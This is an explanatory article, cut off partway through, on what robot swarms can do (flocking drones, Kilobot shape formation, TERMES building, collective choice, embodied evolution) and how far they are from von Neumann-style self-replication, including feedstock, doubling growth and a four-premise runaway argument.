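# What robot swarms can do, and how far they are from self-replication

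## What counts as a robot swarm and as a self-replicating machine

A robot swarm is a group of robots whose joint behaviour arises mainly from each robot's local sensing, communication with its neighbours and own decisions. A self-replicating machine is a machine, or a system of machines, that produces a working copy of itself that can also produce copies. The two ideas have separate histories. Swarm robotics was inspired by social insects. The mathematician John von Neumann developed the first rigorous theory of self-replicating machines in the late 1940s, and hardware has followed slowly. *More Recent Developments*, a chapter of Taylor and Dorin's history of the subject, describes laboratory systems that copy themselves by joining prepared units, usually in rather specialised surroundings.

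Robots can already coordinate in large groups. *Sparse robot swarms* (Tarapore, Gross and Zauner, 2020) gives 1,000 robots as an example of how large a swarm can be, though typically in tightly controlled indoor spaces. But coordination alone does not let these robots multiply. A factory made them, and if a tenth of them break, 900 remain.

### Swarms and centrally directed fleets

A robot swarm is defined mainly by decentralised control, meaning that no single computer or robot directs the whole group. *Swarm Robotic Behaviors and Current Applications* (2020) describes robots that each carry their own processing, sensing and communication equipment, and whose collective behaviour comes only from their interactions. According to Kegeleirs and Birattari's *Towards applied swarm robotics* (2025), researchers usually claim that swarms tolerate faults, adapt to new conditions and keep working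 as they grow. Researchers attribute these properties to redundancy (many robots that can stand in for one another), self-organisation, and short-range sensing and communication.

If one computer tracks every vehicle in a warehouse and plans every route, the vehicles are a centrally directed fleet rather than a swarm, although hundreds of them moving without collisions may look like one. They stop if they lose their link to the computer. In a swarm, two robots that meet in an aisle would sense each other, perhaps exchange a short message, and settle between themselves which goes first. If any one robot is removed, the rest carry on under the same rules. The drawback is that no robot sees the whole floor.

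A robot swarm does not have to be large or made up of simple robots. Şahin (2005), in *Swarm Robotics*, described the approach as one for large numbers of relatively simple robots, but *From animal collective behaviors to swarm robotic cooperation* (2023) sets the minimum at three cooperating robots with little or no human control. *Signalling and social learning in swarms of robots* (2025) treats a robot's limits as relative to the size and layout of the group. On that reading, even hypothetical self-aware, talking robots would form a swarm if communication delays forced them to coordinate locally.

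There is also no sharp line between a swarm and a centrally controlled group. Kegeleirs and Birattari argue that a group guided by a leader, whether a central system or another robot, can still organise itself at the level of the individual robots, and that insisting on fully decentralised control has held the field back. That seems reasonable, so the definition above says "mainly".

A modular robot is a different thing again: a robot built from repeated units that can join, separate and rearrange. Its units may or may not behave as a swarm. Mondada, Gambardella and colleagues (2005), in *The Cooperation of Swarm-Bots*, pointed out that the designers of two well-known modular robots, M-TRAN and PolyBot, had planned both around central control, which made them less robust to failures than a decentralised design. (PolyBot's developers were by then adding a decentralised method.)

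### Assembly, repair, manufacture and replication

Four abilities often run together in descriptions of advanced robots. Counting the machines before and after is a good way to pull them apart.

In self-assembly, existing units join into a larger structure without making any new units. For example, a hundred robots might link up to form a bridge. *Roadmap for Animate Matter* (2024) treats self-assembly as a distinctive branch of swarm robotics.

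Self-repair means that a machine restores its own function after damage, for instance by replacing a failed part or routing signals around it. Unlike self-replication, it doesn't increase the number of machines. The same design can support both, and engineers on the Embryonics project of the late 1990s wanted to build integrated circuits that could repair and replicate themselves. But a machine could be good at one and still be unable to do the other.

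Automated manufacture is production with little or no human labour, and it can increase the number of robots. Suppose a factory uses robot arms to build more arms of the same model. This is not yet replication, because a finished arm cannot make another arm on its own. The whole factory made the arms, including its presses, furnaces, conveyors and software, so it would have to build a second factory to count as self-replicating.

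To count as self-replicating, a machine must build another that can do the same. The replicator can be a single robot, or a system of many specialised machines that together build a second such system, even if none of them copies itself.

Von Neumann wanted machines that could pass on changes to their descendants and so evolve. *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, a set of lecture notes, records that he thought it trivial for something to replicate as a growing crystal does, by repeating its own structure. The definition used here is looser, because it requires a working copy that can make further copies but does not require the machines to be able to evolve.

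### Von Neumann's scheme

Von Neumann's lecture *The General and Logical Theory of Automata* (1948) answered an old suspicion that a machine can only make things simpler than itself, and later work still starts from that answer. A lathe, for example, is more complicated than the parts it turns. If this were true of all machines, each generation of copies would be simpler than the last, and replication would eventually stop.

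He imagined a machine in a reservoir where its own elementary parts float about in large numbers. About a dozen kinds of part would be enough. The machine has four components:

- a constructor, A, which reads a description of any machine and builds that machine from the loose parts;
- a copier, B, which duplicates any description without interpreting it;
- a controller, C, which sets the other two to work in turn;
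- a description of A, B and C together, written in the same elementary parts as everything else.

φ(A+B+C) denotes the description of A+B+C. The controller first has the constructor read φ(A+B+C) and build a new A+B+C, which is complete except for a description. The controller then has the copier duplicate φ(A+B+C), inserts the duplicate into the new machine, and releases that machine. There are now two copies of (A+B+C) + φ(A+B+C). *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) describes the copying as happening first, but the order doesn't change the outcome.

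The machine must use its description twice, reading it to build the offspring and copying it so that the offspring can reproduce too. If it only read the description, the offspring would have a constructor, a copier and a controller but no description to work from, so it could not reproduce. Having the description also describe itself would not solve this, because it would then have to include a description of that description, and so on without end, which no finite object can hold. If the machine only copied the description, it would produce more descriptions but no offspring.

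Von Neumann solves this problem by having φ(A+B+C) describe only the machinery, not itself. The next generation still receives the description because the copier duplicates it as a string of marks, without interpreting it. The design isn't circular, because A, B and C are fully specified before anyone writes their description. In *From Idea to Reality*, Taylor and Dorin compare the whole system to an enormously complex Lego kit whose instruction manual is also made of Lego, and which can read, follow and copy the manual by itself.

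Living cells turned out to work in much the same way. Freitas and Merkle match the constructor to ribosomes, which build proteins from genetic instructions, and the copier to DNA polymerase, the enzyme that duplicates DNA. They note that the match is incomplete because cells contain much else.

If the scheme's description also includes another product, such as a solar panel or a house, the system will build that as well as a copy of itself. This makes a replicator interesting to industry, since a machine that produced only more of itself would be of little use.

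Von Neumann's constructor can build any machine that the available parts allow, which is more than replication requires. Pesavento (1995), in *von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Machine*, credits Christopher Langton with showing that a system can reproduce without that general ability, so a machine that can build only itself is enough. The separate description may also be unnecessary, since in the 1970s Richard Laing worked out simple automata that reproduce by inspecting their own structure.

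Von Neumann required much less in another respect, since his scheme leaves out fuel and energy and gives the machine no way to maintain itself against damage, as Taylor and Dorin note. The only version he designed in detail is set on an abstract grid of squares, where the machine and its description fill roughly 200,000 cells. Four decades passed before Pesavento ran a simplified version on a computer. Von Neumann showed that self-replication involves no contradiction, but he left open how a physical machine would get its parts, because in his scheme the reservoir supplies them.

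### What goes in: three levels of feedstock

Feedstock is whatever a replicating system receives from outside, and the choice of feedstock can make self-replication nearly trivial or enormously hard. Von Neumann warned that if the chosen parts are too large and capable, "you lose the problem at the moment of defining it". According to Taylor and Dorin, the German computer pioneer Konrad Zuse made a related point in 1967. He used the term *Rahmen*, or frame, for the surroundings a replicator depends on, including raw materials, energy, information, prefabricated parts and tools. A replicator is less autonomous when it depends on a more elaborate frame.

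Three levels cover most of the claims that people make.

| Feedstock | What arrives from outside | What the system has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Finished modules | Complete robot units, with motors, processors and connectors already inside | Find the units, join them in the right arrangement, pass on the program |
| Manufactured parts | Motors, chips, bearings, beams, cable | Assemble, wire, align and test |
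| Raw materials | Ore, sand, scrap or lunar soil | Extract and refine, make every part (chips included), then assemble |

Von Neumann's imagined machine, which has unusually simple parts, belongs in the middle row. So does a proposal by Will Langford and colleagues to build replicators from thirteen standard types of part. Alex Ellery is aiming for the bottom row, with designs for replicators made only from materials found on the Moon.

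The sentence "this robot builds copies of itself" could be true in any of the three rows. In the first row, it may describe a few minutes of stacking parts. In the last, it would describe a mine, a refinery, a chip plant and an assembly hall, all small enough or well enough organised for their own products to rebuild them. A claim of self-replication therefore means little unless the feedstock is specified. The modular robots that have copied themselves in laboratories used feedstock from the first row.

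Closure is the degree to which a system can make or obtain everything it needs to copy itself without outside help. The score depends partly on whether one counts the parts or weighs them. An imported part is a component that the system needs but cannot make. For example, a lunar factory might produce its own frames, motors and solar panels but get its control chips from Earth. It may make nearly all of its own mass, but each new factory still has to wait for a delivery of chips.

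### Doubling, and the runaway argument

Whether copies can make copies matters because it determines how fast the population can grow. If one machine builds one copy of itself in a fixed period, every copy does the same, and nothing breaks or runs short, the population doubles each period. It reaches 1,024 after ten periods and 1,048,576 (2²⁰) after twenty. An ordinary factory that makes one robot per period would make twenty robots in those twenty periods.

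The doubling time is the time a population of machines takes to double. A population that starts at N₀ and has doubling time T reaches N₀ × 2^(t/T) after time t. One machine becomes about a million after twenty doublings, which take twenty days if T is a day and twenty years if T is a year. This growth stays inconspicuous for a long time, since after ten of the twenty doublings the population is only about a thousandth of its final size. The supply of feedstock also has to grow as fast as the population. Twenty doublings produce about 1.05 million machines, which at 100 kilograms each contain about 105,000 tonnes of material, about half of it added during the last doubling.

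The physicist Freeman Dyson's 1979 thought experiments used self-replicating machines to transform deserts and other planets. He remarked on the feeling of getting something for nothing, since the operation expands with no further human effort once the first machine is running. That prospect is also worrying, and the team that studied self-replicating lunar factories for NASA in 1980 already feared that the technology might get out of control.

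In its simplest form the runaway argument says that a population of self-replicating machines, once started, would go on doubling until it had outgrown anything people could do about it. It rests on four premises:

1. **Full copying.** The machines can make complete working copies of themselves, including whatever does the copying, without human help.
2. **Materials and energy.** Each generation can get enough of both to build the next.
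3. **Copies outpace losses.** Machines produce working copies faster than machines break, wear out or come out defective. If each machine built one copy and then wore out, the population would stay at one for ever.
4. **No effective limit.** Nothing else, whether physical conditions or deliberate action by people, stops the growth before it becomes overwhelming.

The argument requires all four premises to hold at once, and whether the first two hold depends on the feedstock. Machines that copy themselves from finished modules may satisfy the first premise easily, but the second then requires a supply of modules that doubles as fast as the machines do, which an outside factory must provide. Machines that start from ore don't need that factory, but the first premise is harder for them to satisfy because they must be able to make everything the factory would have made.

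The list does not include coordination. Decentralised control does not enable a swarm to build another robot, though it might make a replicating population harder to switch off from one place, which is relevant to the fourth premise.

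## How robot swarms sense, communicate and adapt

Coordination in a swarm starts from what a single robot can find out about its surroundings, which is often very little. Refis, Mahammedi and colleagues (2025), in *From Network Sensors to Intelligent Systems*, reviewed 40 studies of swarm hardware and software from 2014 to 2024. The most common sensor is an infrared proximity sensor, which shines infrared light and measures how much comes back. It works over about 5 to 15 centimetres. For one small wheeled robot, Colias, the reading s is roughly

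s = α cos θ / x² + β

where x is the distance to the object, θ is the angle at which the light strikes it, and β covers background light and the sensor's own offset. The factor α combines the strength of the light, the sensitivity of the sensor and how reflective the object is. Leaving β aside, an object at 10 centimetres returns a quarter of the signal that it would at 5. The robot sees only s, however, so it can't distinguish a pale object at 10 centimetres from one at 5 centimetres that reflects a quarter as much light. Swarm algorithms have to work with readings like this, and with hardware that varies so much between projects that Refis and colleagues count the lack of standards among the reasons swarms are rare outside laboratories.

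Robots also learn from one another. *Signalling and social learning in swarms of robots* distinguishes cues, which a robot picks up by observing its surroundings, from signals, which another robot sends on purpose. A neighbour's direction of travel is a cue if a robot detects it with a camera and a signal if the neighbour broadcasts it by radio. A robot therefore needs a working channel to receive signals and a good enough sensor to pick up cues.

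### Flocking

Most flocking software descends from a computer model of bird flocks that Craig Reynolds published in 1987. Each simulated bird follows three rules: separation (move away from neighbours that are too close), alignment (match the neighbours' velocity) and cohesion (stay near the middle of the group). For robot i, with position rᵢ and velocity vᵢ, one simple way to write the update is

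vᵢ(next) = vᵢ + s Σ (rᵢ − rⱼ)/dᵢⱼ + a (v̄ − vᵢ) + c (r̄ − rᵢ)

The sum runs over every neighbour j closer than a safe distance, and dᵢⱼ is the distance to that neighbour, so each term is a push of fixed size directly away from it. Here v̄ and r̄ are the average velocity and position of all the neighbours robot i can detect. The constants s, a and c set the strength of separation, alignment and cohesion. Suppose a robot flies north at 4 metres per second while its neighbours average 6. If a is 0.5, alignment adds 1 metre per second, and each further update halves the remaining gap. The robot doesn't need to know the flock's size or which robots are in it.

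Real drones easily upset this scheme because their information is late. A drone that acts on a one-second-old message from a neighbour flying at 8 metres per second may be reacting to a position 8 metres out of date. It corrects too late, overshoots, and sets off the same error in the drones around it. Vásárhelyi, Virágh and colleagues (2018), in *Optimized flocking of autonomous drones in confined environments*, dealt with this by building the drones' limited braking ability into the alignment rule. Two drones may differ in velocity only by as much as they could shed in the space between them. The permitted difference is

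D(r) = p r, close to the stopping point

D(r) = √(2Ar − A²/p²), further out

where r is the distance left before a stopping point set in front of the neighbour, A is the preferred deceleration and p is a constant that smooths the final approach. With illustrative values of 4 metres per second squared for A and 2 per second for p, the permitted difference is 8.7 metres per second at 10 metres and only 2 at 1 metre. A drone corrects only the excess over this limit (a small difference is always acceptable, whatever the distance). Separation is a simple push that grows as two drones get closer. The model has no cohesion rule at all, and virtual walls around the flying area keep the flock together instead.

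Vásárhelyi and colleagues flew 30 quadcopters at the same altitude in a square arena 200 to 260 metres across, at 4, 6 and 8 metres per second. The flights lasted 10 to 15 minutes, depending on battery and wind. No drone hit another, and the flock kept clear of the walls and of obstacles inside the arena. Without obstacles, the flock settled into circling or flying back and forth along the diagonals, although nobody had programmed either pattern. Closest neighbours were 12 to 30 metres apart on average. That is sparse for a flock, but the drones' satellite positions could be off by 2 or 3 metres.

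These drones tracked one another by radio rather than by sight. Each worked out its own position by satellite navigation and broadcast it with its velocity in 46-byte packets. Nearby drones typically received only 40 to 80% of the packets. Reception was nearly perfect within 20 metres, and long gaps became common beyond 50, which suits a flock because the nearest neighbours matter most. When messages stopped arriving, a drone estimated its neighbour's position by extending its path in a straight line. Control was fully decentralised, since every drone ran the calculation on its own computer, but the flock still depended on satellites and a shared radio channel.

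The same group has since flown far more than 30 drones at once. *Decentralized traffic management of autonomous drones* (Balázs, Vicsek and colleagues, 2023) mentions a later flock of 52 and describes 100 drones flying in a circle of 125 metres' radius. Each of the 100 had its own destination, so instead of flocking, they had to cross one another's paths. Every drone broadcast its position, velocity and destination several times a second. It planned a velocity that would keep it clear of its neighbours' projected paths and added corrections for separation and alignment. Because the plan and the corrections worked together continuously, the plan did not have to be perfect. In simulation the method handled up to 5,000 drones. Drone shows have put more than 5,000 real drones in the air, but those follow paths programmed in advance and resolve no conflicts in flight.

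Other groups have tried to reduce the dependence on satellites and radio. *Vision-based Drone Flocking in Outdoor Environments* (2020) describes drones that detect their neighbours in all-round camera images and apply Reynolds's rules to them. In 2022 Xin Zhou and colleagues at Zhejiang University flew ten palm-sized drones through a bamboo forest, each mapping obstacles with its own camera and planning its own path. *Visibility-Aware Cooperative Tracking with Decentralized LiDAR-Based Aerial Swarms* (2025) reports a test in which four drones carrying lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, followed another drone through dense forest at up to 3 metres per second. They had no map beforehand. They spread out around the target in a rough tetrahedron, hit nothing, and never let a tree block their view of it.

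Verdoucq, Trendafilov and colleagues (2025), in *Flocking phase transition and threat responses in bio-inspired autonomous drone swarms*, tested how much a flock's behaviour depends on the strength of its rules. Each of their ten outdoor drones responded to just two influential neighbours. With weak alignment the drones stayed together but pointed in all directions, and with strong alignment they flew in parallel like a school of fish. The flock was most sensitive to disturbance at intermediate alignment. When the team sent in an intruder drone, the flock turned away together, spread out briefly, and was well aligned again within seconds.

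Without an intruder, the sensitive region was at alignment strengths of 0.05 to 0.075 in simulations and 0.1 to 0.2 in the real drones. The field data were sparse and included one clear outlier. In simulation, a flock of 20 drones needed about twice the alignment strength of a flock of ten to fly equally straight. The rules could stay the same as the swarm grew, but somebody would have to retune the alignment strength. A population that kept doubling would need this repeatedly unless it could retune itself.

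The two 2025 experiments added better sensing in cluttered places and a controlled response to a threat, though neither used more drones than flew together in 2018.

### Forming shapes and joining together

A robot has to work out its position to take its place in a planned shape, but not to stay with a flock. The best-known demonstration of this used Kilobots, robots about 3 centimetres wide that vibrate to shuffle along on stiff legs. A Kilobot exchanges infrared messages with others up to about 10 centimetres away. It can estimate a neighbour's distance from the brightness of the signal, but it can't tell the neighbour's direction.

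In 2014 Michael Rubenstein, Alejandro Cornejo and Radhika Nagpal described, in *Programmable self-assembly in a thousand-robot swarm*, how 1,024 Kilobots arranged themselves into shapes such as a starfish and the letter K. The researchers gave every robot the same program and the same image of the target, and placed four "seed" robots to mark where the shape should begin. The rest was up to the robots:

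1. **Counting hops.** A seed robot transmits the number 0. Every other robot takes the lowest number it hears from a neighbour and adds one. A robot three steps from the seed therefore holds a 3, and the numbers form a gradient that rises with distance.
2. **Following the edge.** Robots on the outside of the waiting crowd, where the numbers are highest, set off first. Each moves around the edge of the stationary group by keeping a constant distance from the nearest robots in it.
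3. **Finding a position.** A moving robot listens to stationary robots that already know their coordinates. Say three of them report positions (0, 0), (6, 0) and (0, 8), in centimetres, and the robot measures 5 centimetres to each. It must be at (3, 4). Two distances would have left two possible points, so it needs a third.
4. **Stopping.** Once its coordinates fall inside the target image, the robot keeps going until it is about to leave the shape again, or until it comes up against a stopped robot whose hop count is at least as high as its own. Then it stops, and later arrivals can use it as a reference.

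The shape grows outwards in layers. Forming a K on a table took about twelve hours, partly because robots that travel in single file along an edge can go no faster than the slowest one ahead. No robot ever had a view of the whole shape, and no central computer told any of them where to go once the process had started.

*Morphogenesis in robot swarms* (Slavkov, Carrillo-Zapata and colleagues, 2018) describes how a swarm can form shapes without a target image and without any robot working out its coordinates. The method is modelled on embryos, in which genetically identical cells organise themselves into organs and limbs. One explanation of this process, which goes back to Alan Turing, involves two substances. An activator promotes the production of both itself and an inhibitor, which spreads faster. The activator then builds up in isolated spots, because the inhibitor suppresses it in between.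 In a robot swarm, the substances are numbers that each robot updates and sends to its neighbours, and the group can grow outwards at the spots. Swarms of 300 robots formed organic-looking shapes this way, and the shapes withstood damage.

Robots that know their coordinates can build exactly the shape somebody specified, but errors in those coordinates pass from one robot to the next. The embryo-like swarm uses no coordinates, so it avoids these errors but cannot produce a specified shape such as a K. A machine that builds a copy of itself needs precise parts in precise places, so the coordinate-based method is closer to what replication would require, though damage tolerance would also help.

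The robots in both experiments only stood next to one another, but the TeCoBots, built by a team at Colorado State University, physically join. DeGeurin (2026) reported on them in November 2026 in *Robotic slugs with claws can fuse together to create one massive machine*, and *Tensegrity Continuum Robots Enable Task-Adaptive Morphologies for Cooperative Behaviors* (Saikot, Spiegel and colleagues, 2026) describes their design. Each robot is a flexible tube 59 centimetres long, with a claw at each end. Its body is a tensegrity structure, in which stretchy tendons hold stiff carbon-fibre rods in place without rigid joints. Three cables run along its length, and the robot bends by pulling them unequally and shortens by pulling them equally. The claws serve as hands and feet, and they connect robots by gripping another robot's claw or body.

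Three TeCoBots can form a chain, a loop, a loop with a tail, or an H. The shape determines what the group can do:

- In a chain, the end robots take turns to grip the ground while the middle one stretches and contracts.
- In an H, the two parallel robots alternately brace themselves against a duct, and the one between them pushes and pulls the assembly along.
- A closed loop can roll along a large pipe.
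- Two robots joined end to end can roll across a gap that stops a single one.

In one of the longest demonstrations, two robots on the floor pushed a third onto a table 40 centimetres high, where it put a pen in a holder and picked up some scrap paper. It handed the paper down to one of the others, and the three linked into a chain and carried the paper to a bin. In another task, three robots fetched a motor from a supply bin and shut it in a drawer. Two joined claws held against a pull of up to about 43 newtons, the weight of about 4.4 kilograms, although one robot weighs only about 0.6 kilograms without its batteries.

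The word "massive" in the headline overstates their scale. The experiments used two to four robots, and four together weigh about 2.4 kilograms without batteries. The robots are also slow. One moving by stretching and contracting covers 5 millimetres a second on smooth wood, or its own length in about two minutes, though rolling is up to six times faster.

More importantly, the TeCoBots are for now modular robots under remote control rather than a robot swarm. Human operators steered all the changes of shape, using a transmitter connected to a PC to send commands to every robot. (In one caption in the paper, the robots switch "autonomously" between arrangements in the drawer task, but the methods section lists only scripted movement and a separate docking test as exceptions to remote control.) In the docking test, a robot with an added camera and small computer found two printed markers on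 a stationary robot, lined itself up, approached, and closed its claw. This is a useful start and suggests that the team could automate more of the process.

### Choosing together

Sometimes a swarm has to agree on one thing, such as which of two sites to use, even though no robot has compared both carefully and no leader collects votes. One solution comes from honeybees looking for a nest. Robots that favour the better site advertise it for longer, and every robot occasionally adopts what it hears from others.

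In a simple example, ten robots are choosing between two sites. Site A is twice as good as site B, so a robot that favours A advertises it for twice as long. Five robots favour each site at the start, so a listener is twice as likely to hear about A. If every robot copies one randomly heard signal, about two thirds of them will favour A after one round. The odds in favour of A double each round, from 1:1 to 2:1, then 4:1, then 8:1.

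Another rule is to listen to three signals and side with the majority. When two thirds of all signals are for A, the chance that at least two out of three will be for A is (2/3)³ + 3 × (2/3)² × (1/3), or about 74%. The swarm now agrees sooner. But the majority rule amplifies whichever opinion is already common, and that can be the wrong one. Suppose nine robots have settled on B by the time a single scout discovers A. The average number of robots in favour of A then develops like this:

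| Rule | Start | After 1 round | After 2 rounds | After 3 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy one signal | 5 | 6.7 | 8.0 | 8.9 |
| Majority of three | 5 | 7.4 | 9.4 | 10.0 |
| Copy one signal, late discovery | 1 | 1.8 | 3.1 | 4.7 |
| Majority of three, late discovery | 1 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 |

On average, the better site wins even when few robots favour it at first if each robot copies one signal, but it loses if robots follow the majority. A small swarm can still lose the better site by chance under either rule. With one scout, the chance that no robot favours A after the first round is about 13% when robots copy and about 40% when they follow the majority. More robots or more scouts would reduce this risk under both rules.

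Gabriele Valentini and colleagues tested the two rules on 100 Kilobots in 2016 and found the same trade-off. The majority rule was faster, but copying was more accurate. Which rule is better depends on how serious a mistake would be. The majority rule would probably suit a swarm choosing shelter from a storm, and copying would suit one choosing a site for a factory.

The US military's flight of 103 small Perdix drones, announced in 2017, was more spectacular than the 100 Kilobots but is much weaker evidence. Vásárhelyi's group judged from the video that the drones collectively chose one of several preset targets and then flew there individually. But the military did not publicly explain how the drones were controlled or whether they could avoid collisions, and Balázs and colleagues decline to treat similar footage of 100 fixed-wing drones as a scientific result.

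### Coordination through marks in the environment

Robots can also coordinate without exchanging messages, by reacting to what others have already done. Termites build this way. When one termite leaves a pellet of soil, the pellet changes what the next one does there. Biologists call this stigmergy. The growing mound is a cue, as defined above, that remains after the termites that made it have left.

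Justin Werfel, Kirstin Petersen and Radhika Nagpal built TERMES, a team of robots that works on this principle, and published it in 2014. A person specifies a structure made of identical bricks. Before work begins, a computer translates the design into a one-way route over the building site and rules for where a brick may go. The robots then work without further direction. Each one fetches a brick, walks around the structure to the entrance, climbs on and follows the route. It adds its brick at the first permitted place where the heights of the neighbouring stacks pass a local test, then leaves to fetch another.

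The test is necessary because a TERMES robot can't climb a step more than one brick high or fit a brick into a slot between two others. If robots put bricks wherever the plan had room for one, they would soon wall off parts of the site or leave gaps that no robot could fill. By checking the neighbouring heights, a robot makes sure that its brick won't get in the way of later ones. Three robots built structures together under these rules, without any information about how many others there were or what they had done. The same program works for one robot or several, because each robot gets all the information it needs about progress from the bricks already in place.

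This makes the team very tolerant of robots that break down, because the others see the same half-finished wall and carry on. A misplaced brick is more serious, since it misleads every robot that comes after. Much of the intelligence went into the preparation. A conventional computer with a view of the whole design worked out the order of construction, and the bricks were ready-made in a shape that suited the robots' grippers and legs.

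### Adapting before and after deployment

In all of these experiments, people settled the rules before the robots started work. *Signalling and social learning in swarms of robots* calls this approach "design then deploy", a term that also covers cases where a computer does the designing. Vásárhelyi's 30-drone flock is one such case. Its flocking model has 11 adjustable numbers, which interact in ways that make tuning by hand hopeless, so the team used an evolutionary algorithm to set them.

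The computer tries 100 candidate settings, each in a realistic ten-minute simulation of 100 drones. It scores every flight on six measures, including collision risk, speed and how well the drones' directions agree. Each measure lies between 0 and 1, and the overall score is their product, so one very low value makes the overall score low even if the other five are high. The better settings guide the choice of the next 100. Running 150 generations, or 15,000 flights, took a supercomputer two to six days. Flying them for real, one after another, would take 104 days without a break, and bad settings would destroy drones.

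In the search, gentle repulsion between drones over a longer distance worked better than the strong, short-range repulsion the engineers had assumed was best. Relying on the score alone was dangerous, however, because tight flocks scored well and the best settings therefore allowed an occasional collision. The team strengthened the repulsion by hand before the real flights and accepted a looser flock.

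All 30 drones ran the same settings. This common simplification reduces a problem about many robots to a search for a single set of numbers. But if the real environment differs from the simulated one, or changes later, the robots keep following rules that don't suit it.

Alternatively, the robots can learn in the environment where they work. In the basic version, each robot has a controller, usually a small neural network, whose behaviour depends on a list of numerical weights. The robot acts for a while and scores its own performance from what it can observe locally. It then sends some or all of its weights to nearby robots, perhaps with its score. A robot that receives better weights adopts them, with small random changes, and tries again. Good controllers spread from neighbour to neighbour without a central computer. Researchers call this embodied evolution or social learning.

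Richard Watson, Sevan Ficici and Jordan Pollack demonstrated embodied evolution on eight small robots in 2002. The robots had the simple task of finding their way to a light, and the controllers that evolved on them did better than one the researchers had written by hand. Many implementations on real robots have followed, and *Signalling and social learning in swarms of robots* describes the field as remarkably successful in this respect compared with other work on groups of learning robots.

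The hard part is scoring each robot. A robot should get credit for what it adds to the whole swarm's performance, but it can sense only what is near it. Engineers call this the credit assignment problem. An exact score requires comparing how every possible subgroup would perform with and without the robot. Ten robots have 1,024 subgroups (counting the empty one), and 30 have more than a billion. So in practice an engineer writes a formula that each robot can apply to itself, and hopes it rewards behavior that helps the swarm.

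If a robot's score doesn't reflect how well the whole swarm does, the swarm will learn the wrong behaviour. For example, if robots that collect objects score themselves by the number they bring home, a controller that snatches objects from neighbours will score well and spread, although the swarm collects no more than before, and possibly less. *Signalling and social learning in swarms of robots* compares the controllers' weights to Richard Dawkins's selfish genes, because the weights that spread to the most robots are those that raise the score, whether or not they help with the task. Competition between robots can also make their signals less efficient. But robots that share many of the same weights can evolve to help each other even when this puts them at a disadvantage, much as animals help their relatives.

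For tasks that engineers can simulate well, designing the robots' behaviour in advance currently seems better than having them learn it on board. Advance design produced a flock of 30 drones that flew without colliding, whereas the clearest early success of on-board learning was eight robots driving towards a lamp. On-board learning becomes more attractive when nobody can simulate the conditions in advance, or when the robots will be out of reach for years.

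### What a replicating system could use

Most of these abilities would be useful to a self-replicating system that spread its work over many machines, though one with a single central controller could need none of them. The machines would have to carry material past one another, which is closer to the 100-drone traffic experiment than to flocking. They would have to put parts in exact places, as Kilobots position themselves, and in an order that doesn't block later steps, as TERMES robots lay bricks. Sturdy connectors like the TeCoBots' claws would help with assembly. As the population grew, it would also need to choose new sites and adjust its rules to its size and to conditions its designers had not foreseen.

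None of these abilities produces another robot. Joining three TeCoBots together, for example, doesn't increase the number of robots. TERMES comes closest to manufacturing because its robots build new structures, but they build them from ready-made bricks, and the structures can't fetch bricks as the robots do.

Researchers in embodied evolution say that robots reproduce when one passes a list of controller weights to another. In von Neumann's terms, these robots have a copier, which duplicates a description, but no constructor. Random changes to the weights provide the heritable variation he wanted. However, each new controller needs a body that already exists, so Watson's population could improve for as long as its batteries lasted but would still consist of eight robots.

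## What keeps robot swarms out of everyday use

Robot swarms have done well in demonstrations, but hardly anyone uses them for work. In June 2025 Kegeleirs and Birattari knew of no reported case of a robot swarm in commercial or industrial use. They note that most research had relied on simulations or on small robots with limited sensors, motors and computers. They attribute the lack of practical use to these robots' limitations and to an overly narrow idea of what a swarm should be.

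The two problems are connected. To keep the "swarm" label, researchers want many robots that act only on local information, so they buy cheap ones and then simplify the task until those robots can manage it. In foraging experiments, for instance, robots are supposed to find objects and bring them home, as they might in a warehouse. Usually they just drive to where an object would be and back, without picking anything up. Laboratory robots also tend to work close together, whereas robots searching a coastline would be far apart and often out of contact.

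Kegeleirs and Birattari would start with better robots, equipped with cameras, reliable radios and modern standard software, and preferably developed with industry. They also want researchers to stop treating a swarm as a closed system that has to do everything itself. For example, a swarm might be good at mapping a collapsed building for human rescuers even if it is bad at rescuing people. Where a company controls the building its robots work in, adapting that building to the robots may be easier than making robots that can cope with any building.

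### The robots researchers can afford

Refis and colleagues reviewed 40 studies and counted more than 20 hardware platforms and at least seven ways of communicating, including Wi-Fi, Bluetooth, infrared, sound and electric fields. Robots from different projects mostly can't exchange messages, and moving software from one to another means rewriting much of it. Better sensors are also expensive. A depth camera costs $150 to $300, compared with $5 to $10 for an infrared distance sensor.

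That camera would cost more than some entire robots. The blog Demesos (2015) compared robots from real swarm experiments, including these three:

| Robot | Price | Diameter | Speed | Battery life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colias | $37 | 4 cm | 35 cm/s | 1–3 hours |
| Kilobot | $111 | 3.3 cm | 1 cm/s | 3–24 hours |
| e-puck | $850 | 7 cm | 13 cm/s | 1–10 hours |

At these prices, a thousand Kilobots cost $111,000 and a thousand e-pucks $850,000. HeRo 2.0, which has a 3D-printed body, costs roughly a tenth as much as the e-puck. Wevolver's *HeRo 2.0, an ultra-low cost 3D-printed robotics platform, could open swarm robotics* puts the e-puck's price at $975. But the largest swarms consist of very simple robots. Refis and colleagues found that robots with several kinds of sensor and radio work in groups of dozens at most, while Kilobot swarms have exceeded a thousand.

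### From simulation to hardware

Simulated robots cost almost nothing, so researchers often develop control software on them first. Every simulator leaves something out, such as a slightly bent wheel or a dusty floor, and a computer searching for the best behaviour can easily find one that works only because those details are missing. Roboticists call the resulting loss of performance on real machines the reality gap. Kilobots, for example, move by vibrating, and their movement depends heavily on the surface under them, so behaviours designed in idealised simulations broke down on real tables.

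One safeguard is to test the software in a second simulator, deliberately made different from the first. Software that fails there was probably relying on quirks of the original. Another safeguard is to give the computer less freedom in designing the software. In a family of methods called AutoMoDe, people write simple modules, such as a behaviour or a test for a black floor, and the computer only chooses how to combine and tune them. A neural network can represent many more behaviours, so it can also fit the simulator's peculiarities more easily.

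Moving from one kind of real robot to another causes similar trouble. For example, the random-search settings that work best on Kilobots do badly on e-pucks. Kegeleirs and Birattari call this wider problem the deployment gap. The gap weakens the argument that researchers can work out the principles on cheap robots now and transfer them to industrial ones later.

### Messages, positions and batteries

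When two robots that share a radio channel transmit at the same moment, a listener may receive neither message. Ten robots form 45 pairs whose messages could collide, 100 form 4,950, and 1,000 form 499,500. Refis and colleagues therefore describe message collisions in broadcast systems as growing with the square of the number of robots. Robots that resend lost messages add more traffic.

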